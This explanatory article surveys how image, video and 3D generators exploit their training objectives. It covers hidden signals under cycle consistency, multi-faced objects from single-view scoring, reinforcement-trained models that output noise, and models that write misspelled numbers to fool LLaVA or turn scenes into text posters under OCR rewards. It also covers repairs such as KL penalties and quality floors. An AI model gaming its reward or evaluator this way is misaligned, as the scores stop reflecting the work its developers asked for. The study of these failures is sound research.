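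| Repair | Two stains similar to the familiar one | CD68 and CD34 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Extra channel | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| Random noise | 0.872 | 0.709 |
| New loss | 0.856 | 0.730 |

The extra channel made results worse on the stains where it should have helped most. Nisar and colleagues think that features which belonged in the visible image also went into the extra channel. The cycle loss is equally low whichever channel carries the information, so it doesn't keep those features in the visible image. Random noise worked best for the similar stains, perhaps because their hidden signals are fainter and easier to disrupt.

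*Bootstrap Your Generator* (Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues, 2026) uses cycle consistency to train a newer kind of generator, one that edits images and video from written instructions. The editor makes a change, then applies the opposite instruction, which should recover the original. A separate loss uses an existing image generator to push the result towards the requested change.

When Tewel and colleagues removed that separate loss, the editor learned to leave pictures as they were, because an unchanged picture matches the original perfectly after the round trip. Its score for preserving the source rose from 7.6 to 9.8 out of 10, while its score for making the requested edit fell from 8.3 to 0.6. This failure is much easier to catch than a hidden signal because anyone can see that the picture hasn't changed.

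## Three-dimensional objects with several faces

Many programs that make three-dimensional objects from a written description use an evaluator that scores each view of the object separately, so an animal with a face on every side often scores better than a normal one. CycleGAN's discriminators have a similar limitation, because they score a generated map without the photograph it came from.

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) introduced the method behind these programs in *DreamFusion*. Image generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, but 3D objects are much scarcer. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance*, compare collections of five billion images with public collections of only tens of millions of 3D objects. DreamFusion needs no 3D data because it uses Imagen, an image generator trained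 only on flat pictures, to evaluate views of an object while a program shapes it.

### Shaping an object with an image model

DreamFusion stores the object as a small neural network. For any point in space, the network returns a colour and a density, which is how opaque the point is. To make a picture, a renderer follows a line of sight from the camera through each pixel and combines the colours along it.

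The network's settings start out random, and the program then repeats a short cycle 15,000 times, which takes about an hour and a half. It picks a random camera position and light, renders the object and adds random noise to the picture. The image model receives the noisy picture and the description, and estimates the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it really added and adjusts the object. Poole and colleagues call the method score distillation sampling, and its gradient is

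∇_θ L_SDS = E[ w(t) × (ε̂(z_t; y, t) − ε) × ∂x/∂θ ].

Here θ stands for the settings of the object's network, and x is the picture rendered from it. The program adjusts these settings to lower L_SDS, and ∇_θ denotes its slope with respect to each setting. The added noise is ε, and t is the noise level. The noisy picture is z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise. The description is y, and ε̂ is the image model's estimate of the noise. The weight w(t) makes some noise levels count more than others. The last factor, ∂x/∂θ, is how much each pixel changes with each setting, and it converts the correction to the picture into a correction to the object. E is the average over the random choices.

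Suppose the program adds 0.3 units of noise to one pixel and the image model estimates 0.5. The model's estimate includes some of the pixel's real brightness, so a more plausible picture would be darker there. The difference of 0.2 is positive, so the program changes the object to darken the pixel. If the estimate equals the added noise, that pixel needs no change.

The full derivative of the image model's training loss includes one more factor, which measures how the noise estimate changes with the picture. Poole and colleagues dropped it because it took a lot of computation and was poorly conditioned at low noise levels.

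### Why extra faces raise the score

Generated three-dimensional objects often have several faces. Researchers call this the multi-face problem or the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. *MVDream* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a two-faced horse generated from the description "a photo of a horse walking".

The bias comes from the training pictures, because people mostly photograph animals from the front. Zhang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 6,762 training pictures by viewpoint and found that front views dominated. An image model trained on such pictures treats a face as the most plausible view of a dog, wherever the camera is.

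The invented scores in the following table show what happens when a program adds up the scores for three views. In the lower half, the program also adds "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the description it gives the image model, to match each view.

| Prompt | Object | Front | Side | Back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No view words | Normal dog | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| No view words | Faces at front and back | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
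| No view words | Faces on all three sides | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| View words | Normal dog | 10 | 9 | 6 | 25 |
| View words | Faces at front and back | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| View words | Faces on all three sides | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22 |

Without view words, the three-faced dog scores highest, six points ahead of the normal one. With view words, it scores lowest, but the two-faced dog still beats the normal one by a point because the words "back view" don't lower a face's score enough. No single picture of the two-faced dog is very implausible, and this evaluator never compares the front with the back, which is the only way to see the fault.

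Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*. Score distillation lowers a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = −E_q[log p] − H(q).

Here q is the distribution of noisy pictures from one camera, and p is the image model's distribution for the description. The first part falls as the pictures become more probable under p. The entropy, H(q), measures how varied the pictures from that camera are. But one object seen from one camera gives a single picture plus a fixed amount of noise, so H(q) is the same whatever the object looks like. So the program can only make each view as probable as possible, independently of the others, and for a dog the most probable view is the face.

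Wang and colleagues classify the repeated faces as mode collapse. Their fix adds a term that rewards high entropy in the pooled pictures from all cameras. This entropy is low when every view looks the same, so the term encourages variety, but it doesn't measure whether each camera gets the right view.

### Measures that missed the fault

Poole and colleagues evaluated their objects with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They measured how often CLIP picked the right caption from a list for a rendered view. When they compared simplified versions of DreamFusion on plain coloured pictures, the most basic version, whose prompts had no words describing the viewing angle, scored highest even though its bulldog had several heads. CLIP was a held-out evaluator, but like the training objective, it scored one picture at a time, so it had the same weakness.

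A related failure is a flat surface with a squirrel painted on it, which looks the same as a solid squirrel from some angles. Poole and colleagues discouraged this by sometimes rendering the object in plain white during optimisation, which leaves a painted surface blank. They also used white renders for testing. In colour, their rebuilt version of an earlier system, Dream Fields, matched the right caption 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for DreamFusion. In white, Dream Fields scored 1.3 percent and DreamFusion 42.5 percent.

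The same experiment shows why a system should be evaluated with a model that was not used to optimise it. Dream Fields optimises its output against CLIP. When Poole and colleagues tested that output with the same version of CLIP, it scored 99.9 percent, while real photographs scored 79.1 percent.

### Oversaturated colour

Score distillation also tends to produce garish colours and overly smooth surfaces. This is a separate fault, which a dog with one face can have too. It comes largely from a setting called guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the description:

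ε̂ = (1 + ω) × (estimate with the description) − ω × (estimate without it).

Poole and colleagues set ω to 100, far higher than image generators normally use, because lower values gave blurry objects. If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.5 and 0.4, the guided estimate is 50.5 − 40, or 10.5. Shi and colleagues made the colours more natural by rescaling the result of this calculation, which does nothing about extra faces. (Training on predicted human preferences can also oversaturate pictures, but there the cause is the reward.)

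### Asking for the right view

DreamFusion tries to prevent extra faces by adding the viewing direction to the text prompt. It adds "overhead view" when the camera is more than 60 degrees above the horizontal, and otherwise blends the encodings of "front view", "side view" and "back view" according to the camera's direction.

Image models are poor at following words that specify a view, such as "side" or "back". In *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for flat pictures of pandas, lions and peacocks. It produced an acceptable side view 42.0 percent of the time and an acceptable back view only 14.6 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the word "back" had less influence inside the model as the description became more complex.

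In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024) ran several systems on the same 100 descriptions, half of animals and half of objects, and inspected the results by hand. They found the multiple-face fault in 69 of DreamFusion's 100 results, though their count includes subtler errors, such as a corgi with three ears. They used a public reconstruction of DreamFusion because Google had not released the original.

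Armandpour and colleagues used a method called Perp-Neg to try to make the image model follow its prompt. Image generators can take a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. For an image of a panda from behind, the obvious negative prompt is "a panda, front view". But both prompts mention a panda, so subtracting the negative prompt also removes much of the panda. With ordinary subtraction, the success rate for back views fell to 2.0 percent.

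Perp-Neg subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's influence that is perpendicular to the main prompt's. Suppose the main prompt pushes the picture by (4, 0) and the negative prompt by (3, 2). Ordinary subtraction leaves (1, −2), which loses three quarters of the push towards the requested picture. The perpendicular part of (3, 2) is (0, 2), and subtracting that leaves (4, −2), which keeps the full push and still moves the picture away from the front view.

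In flat pictures, Perp-Neg raised the success rate to 73.1 percent for side views and 40.4 percent for back views. The effect on 3D objects was smaller. Armandpour and colleagues made 14 objects for each of six descriptions. With Perp-Neg, 17 of the 84 objects were free of the multiple-face fault, compared with 6 of 84 without Perp-Neg. None of the 14 pigs came out right. Fei and colleagues found an even smaller improvement, from 69 faulty objects to 64, which could be chance.

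Choosing how strongly to subtract is part of the difficulty. Armandpour and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each description, while *Instant3D* (2023) calls the choice critical and proposes adjusting the strength automatically. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *ConsDreamer*, that Perp-Neg corrects only the image model's final output, after the preference for front views has already shaped the model's internal calculations.

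Zhang and colleagues intervene earlier, with a method that strengthens the influence of the view words inside the image model and begins with a short description, such as "a corgi puppy", before adding detail. It also uses CLIP to check the picture that the image model is steering towards, and skips the update if that picture doesn't match the requested view. On 20 descriptions, the share of faulty objects fell from 80 to 35 percent for DreamFusion, and from 75 or 80 percent to between 30 and 35 percent for two later systems. The sample is small enough that a single object changes the share by five percentage points. The method still works poorly on rare kinds of object, and CLIP can assess viewpoint only roughly.

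### Scoring several views together

Even if an image model always matched the view named in the prompt, the resulting object could be inconsistent. Shi and colleagues give the example of an eagle that looks straight ahead when seen from the front and to its right when seen from behind. Both pictures show the body from the correct side, but a single three-dimensional eagle cannot match both.

The MVDream model therefore generates four views together, from cameras spaced evenly around the object. An ordinary image model has layers that relate each part of a picture to the other parts. In MVDream, these layers relate each part to every part of all four pictures, so the face in one view affects what is plausible in the others. In the invented example, an evaluator that relates the views in this way could deduct 10 points for each extra face, and the normal dog would win with or without view words.

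Shi and colleagues trained MVDream on rendered views of 3D models. About 30 percent of the time, they trained it as an ordinary image generator instead, to keep its knowledge of subjects missing from that collection. They also compared versions that differed only in the number of views. The one-view version had exact camera positions as input but still produced many extra faces, which they attribute partly to imperfect camera labels. Extra faces were much rarer with two views and almost disappeared with four.

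Fei and colleagues found no faulty objects among MVDream's 100. The table compares some of their counts with the share of renders for which CLIP picked the right caption. ProlificDreamer is a variant of score distillation that produces sharper textures. Fei and colleagues developed the two-stage system.

| System | Faulty objects out of 100 | Right caption picked |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 69 | 55% |
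| DreamFusion with Perp-Neg | 64 | 54% |
| ProlificDreamer | 78 | 75% |
| MVDream | 0 | 64% |
| Two-stage system, first stage only | 1 | 57% |
| Two-stage system, complete | 6 | 74% |

An engineer who relied on the caption test would choose ProlificDreamer, the system with the most faulty objects in the table. Its individual views look good, but they don't fit together.

The first stage of the two-stage system uses MVDream alone, and the objects tend to look artificial, like the rendered models in its training data. The second stage adds Stable Diffusion as another evaluator. This made the objects more realistic and closer to their descriptions, but Stable Diffusion scores each view separately, and five more objects had the fault.

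MVDream also works at 256 by 256 pixels, half the width and height used by the image model it came from. *MVGaussian* (2024) notes that MVDream's four views still don't match exactly in their details. *A Survey On Text-to-3D Contents Generation In The Wild* (2024) says that models of this kind can overfit the small supply of 3D data, which makes their objects less realistic and less faithful to the description. Still, changing only the evaluator can help. *Dream-in-Style* (2024), a method for making 3D objects in a chosen artistic style, produced extra faces when it used Stable Diffusion and fewer when it switched to MVDream.

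### Giving every pose an equal share

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RecDreamer*, keep the ordinary image model and correct its preference for fronts. They replace its distribution of pictures, p(x), with

p̃(x) = p(x) × Σ_c [f(c)/p(c)] × p(c|x).

Here c is a pose, such as front, back, left or right. p(c) is the share of pictures that now have that pose, f(c) is the desired share, and p(c|x) is the probability that picture x has pose c. Suppose 70 percent of a model's dogs face the camera, 20 percent stand side-on and 10 percent face away. To remove the face's automatic advantage and give each pose a third, the correction multiplies the probability of a front view by about 0.48, a side view by 1.67 and a back view by 3.33.

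A classifier estimates each picture's pose by comparing it with example pictures that the user supplies. The program updates each view's share as it works, so front views lose weight if too many appear. This correction cannot create views that the image model never produces, so Zheng and colleagues also add phrases such as "from back view" to the description. Even with equal shares, an object could in principle have the right mix of views in the wrong places.

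The evidence for RecDreamer is weaker than its main measure suggests. Zheng and colleagues made objects from 22 descriptions, rendered ten views of each and measured how evenly the views were spread over the poses. With their own classifier, RecDreamer scored 1.249, up from 1.068 for the method it builds on. But the same classifier had guided the optimisation, so this was not an independent test. With a classifier based on CLIP, the score rose only from 1.028 to 1.038. Perp-Neg also scored worse than plain score distillation with the first classifier but better with the second. Their pictures do show more sensible shapes, although some artifacts remain and the surfaces are less smooth than those from plain score distillation.

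### Generators trained on 3D objects

A generator trained directly on 3D objects should be less likely to add extra faces, because it learns from whole animals, almost all with one face. Zhou and colleagues describe such generators as fast and highly consistent for the kinds of object in their training data. The drawbacks they list include the cost of training, weak control over details and poor results on unusual objects, because the available 3D collections contain mostly conventional ones. High consistency suggests that extra faces are rare, at least on familiar objects, but it isn't a count like the one by Fei and colleagues.

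Systems that combine the two approaches can still have the fault. GaussianDreamer starts from a shape made by Shap-E, a generator trained on 3D data, and refines it with score distillation. Fei and colleagues found the fault in 46 of its 100 objects. They found it in 66 of the objects from GSGEN, which uses a similar generator for both the starting shape and the refinement. Evidently, refinement with an evaluator that scores single views can add faces even when the starting shape is sensible.

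Research on score distillation continued into 2026, even though generators trained on 3D data were available. *ConsDreamer*, a repair for score distillation, was accepted by a journal in April of that year, though this doesn't indicate which approach is more common in practice. It removes the preference for certain views from the encoded description before the image model uses it. It also adds a rule that views from nearby angles must look more alike than views from distant ones. A two-faced dog breaks this rule because its front and back, which are 180 degrees apart, look more alike than its front and side.

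## Images tuned to file size, object counts and legible lettering

Developers can train an image generator to optimize any number that a program can compute from a finished picture, such as its file size or the share of requested letters that are legible. This training alters the generator itself, whereas DreamFusion left its image model unchanged. Generators trained this way have produced pure noise, misspelled captions, and posters of large letters in place of scenes.

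### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model makes a picture in many small steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats each step as a decision. At step t, the model is given the prompt c, the step number and a noisy picture x_t, and its decision is the slightly cleaner picture x_(t−1) that it outputs. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score r(x₀, c) of the finished picture x₀.

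Each decision is partly random. The network calculates an average next picture, and the sampler adds noise of a known strength, so a program can work out exactly how probable the chosen picture was. Doing the same for a finished picture would mean adding up every route that could have led to it, which isn't practical. DDPO therefore works step by step and follows the gradient

∇_θ J = E[ Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) × r(x₀, c) ].

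θ stands for the network's settings and J for the expected score. The term ∇_θ log p_θ is the change in settings that would make one decision more likely. Multiplying it by the score makes all 50 decisions behind a high-scoring picture more likely. Black and colleagues first subtract the average score for the same prompt from each picture's score and divide by the spread of those scores, so the decisions behind a below-average picture become less likely.

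The formula uses the score but not its derivative, so the evaluator can be any program that returns a number, even one that isn't differentiable.

### Noise and misspelled numbers

File size was a convenient first test because captions rarely mention it, so a user cannot ask for it in a prompt. Black and colleagues fixed the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and measured file size after JPEG compression. The prompts named 398 kinds of animal. When the model was rewarded for small files, it removed the backgrounds and smoothed the animals. When it was rewarded for large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced only noise.

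JPEG saves space on smooth areas, and noise has none, so noise comes close to maximizing file size. The file sizes were correct, but the score did not measure whether the picture still showed an animal.

In another experiment, the evaluator was LLaVA, a vision-language model that described each picture in words, and a second program compared the description with the prompt. This worked well for odd scenes such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never drawn successfully. The pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training pictures may mostly show such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily.

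The method failed when prompts asked for a particular number of animals. The model learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA is vulnerable to this trick, known as a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture overrides what the picture shows. An evaluator that counted correctly would have rejected the turtles, but a more accurate measure of file size would still have favoured noise.

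Black and colleagues had no general remedy. For each model, they chose the last saved version before its pictures deteriorated. In a separate test, they trained a model on one predictor of human judgments and checked it with another. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second predictor's score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. Checking with a predictor not used in training can help researchers decide when to stop.

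### Checking objects and lettering

GenEval, one of two automatic targets that researchers now commonly use, checks whether a picture contains what a short prompt lists, such as "three trains" or "a laptop below a sports ball". An object detector finds the objects, and a program checks their number, colours and positions. A detector that has to locate each turtle should be harder to fool with a written number than LLaVA was.

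The other target is called OCR, for optical character recognition. The prompt quotes some words, for example a hotel key card sleeve with "Room 1408 Access", and a text reader (a program that transcribes lettering) checks them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, give the usual score as

S = 1 − N_e/N_t,

where N_t is the number of characters requested. N_e is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the transcription into the requested text. If a sign should read SPEED and the program finds SPED, one letter is missing and the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

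Flow-GRPO, a widely used training method, follows DDPO in treating each denoising step as a decision. Many newer generators are flow models, whose output is fixed once the starting noise is chosen, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to each step. It makes a group of pictures for every prompt and replaces each score with an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Four pictures with scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last picture more likely and the first less likely.

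DiffusionNFT, a later method, doesn't need the record of steps. It adds fresh noise to finished pictures and trains the model to denoise towards high-scoring pictures and away from low-scoring ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) that methods of this kind use less memory and often learn faster. In a comparison by Passaro, Lee and colleagues in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in one twenty-fourth of the time Flow-GRPO took.

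Such training can teach useful skills. Before it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a common test model, scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on OCR. *DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026) raised the model's counting score from 0.50 to 0.91 and its position score from 0.24 to 0.90, and standard measures of picture quality also rose slightly.

### Posters instead of scenes

*DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) describes an even faster method. The method makes several pictures for one prompt, fits a linear relationship between differences in the pictures and differences in their scores, and moves the model in the direction that the fit associates with higher scores. With OCR as the only reward, it reached a score of 0.95 after 4.1 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), while DiffusionNFT needed 25.6 on the same hardware.

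The final model scored 0.98, but it often replaced the requested scene with large text on a flat background. The table compares it with the original model and a repaired version that added a penalty for low picture quality. PickScore and ImageReward are models that predict which pictures people prefer.

| Measure | Original model | OCR reward alone | OCR reward with quality floor |
|---|---|---|---|
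| OCR | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 20.32 | 22.17 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | −0.93 | 0.87 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 4.65 | 5.64 |

A two-point fall in PickScore is large, given that the same model gained only 1.65 points when Wang and Pang trained it on PickScore alone. The fall in GenEval shows that the damage was not limited to lettering, because GenEval's prompts describe objects rather than written words.

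Errors in the text reader partly explain why the letters grow. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture whose words a person would read as correct, but they are so slanted that it scored only 0.50. Flow-GRPO training made the lettering larger and straighter, which raised the score to 1.0 but crowded out the rest of the picture. For another prompt, a map became a giant banner. A perfect text reader would remove the advantage of oversized letters, but the OCR score would still not measure the scene.

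Wang and Pang also measured how much the model reused one layout. They shrank each picture to an 8 by 8 grid of brightness values and calculated the average correlation between pictures for different prompts. It was 0.05 for the original model and 0.93 after 40 updates on the OCR reward. A variant of the training that compared more varied pictures reached only 0.52 but still produced flat pages dominated by text, so a moderate correlation doesn't rule out poster-like images.

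### A floor under picture quality

The repair penalises pictures whose quality falls too far below that of other pictures for the same prompt. Wang and Pang define quality, q, as the sum of PickScore divided by 26, a second preference score called HPSv2.1, and CLIPScore, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt. The new reward is

r = OCR + 10 × min(q − q̄ + m, 0),

where q̄ is the average quality of the 24 pictures for that prompt and m is a margin. A picture 0.05 below the average loses 0.5 if m is 0, loses 0.2 if m is 0.03, and loses nothing if m is 0.06.

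Flat posters can fall much further below the average. On a general set of 200 prompts, the model trained on OCR alone scored about 0.21 lower on q than the original model. Even with a margin of 0.06, a poster that far below its group would lose about 1.5, which is more than a perfect OCR score adds.

However, the average moves with the model, so if all 24 pictures are posters of equal quality, none of them is below the floor and the penalty disappears. Wang and Pang therefore used a margin of 0 for the first 40 updates, while the model still made scenes. They then widened it to 0.03, and to 0.06 at update 100, which left more room to improve the lettering.

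With the loose margin of 0.06 from the start, the OCR score reached 0.95 within 40 updates, but the model converged on a cartoon signboard as its template. PickScore stayed at the original model's level, so the repetition did not show up in the quality scores. Each signboard was an acceptable picture by itself, and no part of the reward compared pictures made for different prompts.

Simpler repairs also failed. Adding PickScore directly to the reward kept the scenes, but the OCR score stalled near 0.85. Setting a fixed minimum PickScore two points above the original model's also kept the scenes, and the OCR score reached 0.93 before it stopped improving. Training only on pictures with faulty text still led to flat pages. Penalising departures from the original model at high noise levels prevented the template but also stopped the lettering from improving, perhaps because those early steps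 determine the layout.

The run with the scheduled floor took 41 GPU-hours, about twice as many as the run on OCR alone, and the samples that Wang and Pang inspected kept their scenes. PickScore is weak evidence for this repair because it was part of the reward. The ImageReward and aesthetic scores, which were not part of the reward, both ended slightly above the original model's. But the GenEval score remained well below its starting value, many pictures had a sign in the center, and the lettering tended to be in the same neon style.

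Wang and Pang got better all-round results by training one model on GenEval, OCR and the three quality scores together. The model reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.92 on OCR and 23.82 on PickScore. Training took 404 GPU-hours, almost ten times as many as the scheduled floor needed.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Wang and Pang trained without a KL penalty, the usual safeguard against drift. With one, training maximises

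J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β KL(p_θ‖p_ref).

For a given prompt, p_ref is the original model's distribution of pictures and p_θ is the trained model's. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. The best possible distribution is

p\*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives J = β log Z − β KL(p_θ‖p\*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so J is highest when p_θ equals p\*.

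In an invented example, 99 percent of a model's pictures are scenes with a reward of 0.6, and 1 percent are posters with a reward of 1.0. The optimum multiplies the odds of a poster by exp(0.4/β). If β is 0.1, this factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the share of posters rises to 55 / (55 + 99), or about 36 percent.

| β | Factor favouring posters | Share of posters | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
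| Original model | 1 | 1% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.99 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the model's output from mostly scenes to almost entirely posters. A developer who looked only at average reward would choose the setting in the last row.

The penalty also weakens if the reference model changes during training. Methods such as DiffusionNFT compare the current model with a recent version of itself, which they update as training proceeds. Suppose β is 0.2 and the newly trained model becomes the reference after each round. Each round then multiplies the odds of a poster by e². Two rounds give the same result as β = 0.1 with a fixed reference, and four give the same result as β = 0.05. In *Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu and colleagues warn that a reference which follows the model too closely allows this kind of drift. They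 add a penalty for moving away from the fixed original model and adapt the penalty's strength to the reward.

If two pictures have the same reward, the optimal model keeps their original relative probabilities. A model that started with ten perfectly lettered scenes for every perfectly lettered poster would keep that ratio for any positive β. The penalty therefore helps preserve qualities that the reward leaves out, provided the original model usually gets them right.

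An experiment in *DualHeads* supports this. The method keeps a generator close to a set of reference pictures. When Zhu and colleagues replaced reference pictures from Stable Diffusion with ones from Google's Nano Banana, the OCR score stayed at 0.92 and the generator's style became more photographic. In a separate run on GenEval, the same replacement lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.73, so the choice of reference pictures can also reduce the target score.

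In their comparison of training methods, adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO produced large gains in picture quality, measured by PickScore, with almost no loss of reward. On GenEval, PickScore rose from 21.16 to 22.37 while the GenEval score stayed at 0.95. On OCR, PickScore rose from 21.79 to 22.44 while the OCR score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

Training only approximates the formula. Developers cannot easily calculate the divergence between two distributions of finished pictures, so they usually penalise differences between the two models' predictions at each denoising step. Passaro and colleagues point out that this penalty constrains the denoising steps and controls the distribution of finished pictures only indirectly.

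The right penalty strength also depends on the task. For GDRO, a setting of 6 made the OCR score rise quickly but picture quality collapsed, while 12 worked well. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 led to collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting letters requires smaller changes to a picture than correcting the number and position of objects. Methods also scale the penalty differently, so a strength that suits one may not suit another.

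### Correcting the score for lost quality

GDRO trains on pictures made in advance. To compare it fairly with Flow-GRPO, its developers showed 21 people sets of four pictures, one each from the original generator (FLUX.1), GDRO, and Flow-GRPO at two stages of training. Flow-GRPO's OCR score rose from 0.87 to 0.95 between those stages, but people called the trained models a tie in 83 percent of votes on text accuracy. On general quality, the original model and GDRO each won about a third of the votes, while Flow-GRPO won 18 percent at the earlier stage and 8 percent at the later one.

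Wang and colleagues then looked for an automatic measure that would follow the same trend. They used UnifiedReward, a model that rates pictures from 1 to 5 for match with the prompt, coherence and style. If û is the average of the three ratings and r is the OCR score, then

corrected score = r × (û − 3) + 0.2.

Between the two stages, û fell from 3.40 to 3.29 and the corrected score from 0.548 to 0.481. GDRO had a corrected score of 0.570 and an OCR score of 0.87.

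The ranking of the two Flow-GRPO stages depends on subtracting 3 from û. Wang and colleagues chose 3 because û mostly lies between 3 and 4. The subtraction turns a 3 percent fall in û into a 26 percent fall in the term that multiplies r. If the formula multiplied r by û itself, the later stage would score higher, 3.14 against 2.96. The human votes support the conclusion that the later stage was worse, but the size of the difference in corrected scores has no clear meaning.

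The formula also has to change with the task. GenEval prompts mention only a few objects and no other details, so the rating for how well a picture matches its prompt kept rising while the pictures turned into almost flat drawings. Wang and colleagues therefore left that rating out of the formula for GenEval.

### Comparing models at the same reward

Damage tends to grow as the reward rises, so a method can look safer because its developers stopped training earlier. In the *DualHeads* comparison, for example, centered reward distillation had a PickScore of 22.40 on the OCR task and DiffusionNFT had 20.53. But DiffusionNFT also had the higher OCR score, 0.97 compared with 0.92, so it isn't clear how much of the PickScore difference comes from the method.

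Passaro and colleagues avoid this by choosing a target reward and testing the first saved version of each model that reaches it. They make 64 pictures per prompt and measure drift (how far the pictures' overall statistics have moved from the original model's) and diversity (how much the pictures for one prompt differ from each other). Preference scores such as PickScore can't detect a loss of diversity because they rate each picture separately, so 64 copies of one good picture would all score well.

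The table gives results at a GenEval score of 0.95. RAM is a newer training method, shown with the penalty strength that preserved the most diversity. The last row shows training with an added bonus for pictures that differ from the trained model's other pictures and resemble the original model's.

| Method | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 0.155 |
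| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 0.109 |
| RAM | 113 | 0.184 |
| RAM with bonus | 111 | 0.200 |

DiffusionNFT was much faster than Flow-GRPO but lost more of the original model's variety in reaching the same score. The figures for these two methods come from single models, while those for RAM are averages of three runs. Some loss is desirable because part of the original variety consists of mistakes, such as two trains where the prompt specified three.

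At an OCR score of 0.96, raising the strength of RAM's KL penalty from 2 to 5 reduced drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192, but training took about twice as long. At a strength of 6, the model no longer reached the target in every run. The bonus improved both drift and diversity further, to 125 and 0.197 at a strength of 4.

### Malformed letters that text readers accept

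All these comparisons assume the OCR score is accurate, but text-recognition models often transcribe badly drawn letters as if they were correct. According to Zhu and colleagues, these models infer the intended word from context even when a letter lacks a stroke, and they skip regions that are too blurred or distorted to read. A skipped region adds nothing to the transcription, so it lowers the score only if it was supposed to contain requested text.

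Zhu and colleagues tested whether programs could find the malformed characters in generated pictures. On English text, three specialised text readers each had an F1 score of 0.000, and GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, scored 0.170. The researchers' checker, TextPecker, scored about 0.87 after training on 1.4 million examples. People marked the faulty characters in some of these examples, and a program made others by deleting, swapping or adding strokes in Chinese characters.

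TextPecker's reward gives equal weight to matching the requested words and to the shape of the characters. The shape score is

S_Q = 1 − 5 × (malformed characters / all characters),

with a minimum of 0. If 2 of 40 characters are malformed, it is 0.75. The factor of 5 makes rare errors costly, since one broken letter can spoil a sign.

When Zhu and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with the ordinary OCR reward, the share of well-formed characters on their English test rose from 67.2 to 97.6 percent. The reward removed most malformed letters even though its text reader could not identify them, presumably because well-formed letters are also easier to transcribe. TextPecker's reward raised the share to 98.8 percent. It improved the score for matching the requested words more clearly, from 0.602 with the ordinary reward to 0.719.

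These gains were measured with TextPecker, which had also been the evaluator during training. Independent tests gave mixed results. On two English benchmarks, the usual text accuracy of FLUX.1 was higher with TextPecker's reward than with the ordinary one (0.845 against 0.754, and 0.811 against 0.736), but on a third it was almost the same. For Stable Diffusion on that third benchmark, the usual accuracy rose from 0.513 to 0.596 while TextPecker's word score fell from 0.671 to 0.593. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the usual measure scores malformed text too highly, but errors in TextPecker could also explain the disagreement. TextPecker's reward also has no term for the rest of the picture, so a poster with neat lettering could get the maximum score even if the rest of the image were poor.

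## Images tuned to learned models of human taste

Developers can also train generators to maximise PickScore and ImageReward, the preference scores that revealed the damage in the poster-making generators. A reward for legible text doesn't measure beauty or plausibility, and developers hope a learned model of human taste will. Generators trained on such models have produced garish colours, fused bodies and nearly the same face for every prompt.

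### From choices to scores

Preference models are reward models that learn from people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt. They give each picture a score, r. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes the usual link between scores and choices, called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

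Two pictures with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring picture's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the picture a person chose. The loss is 0.31 if the network gave that picture a 73 percent chance and 1.31 if it gave it 27 percent.

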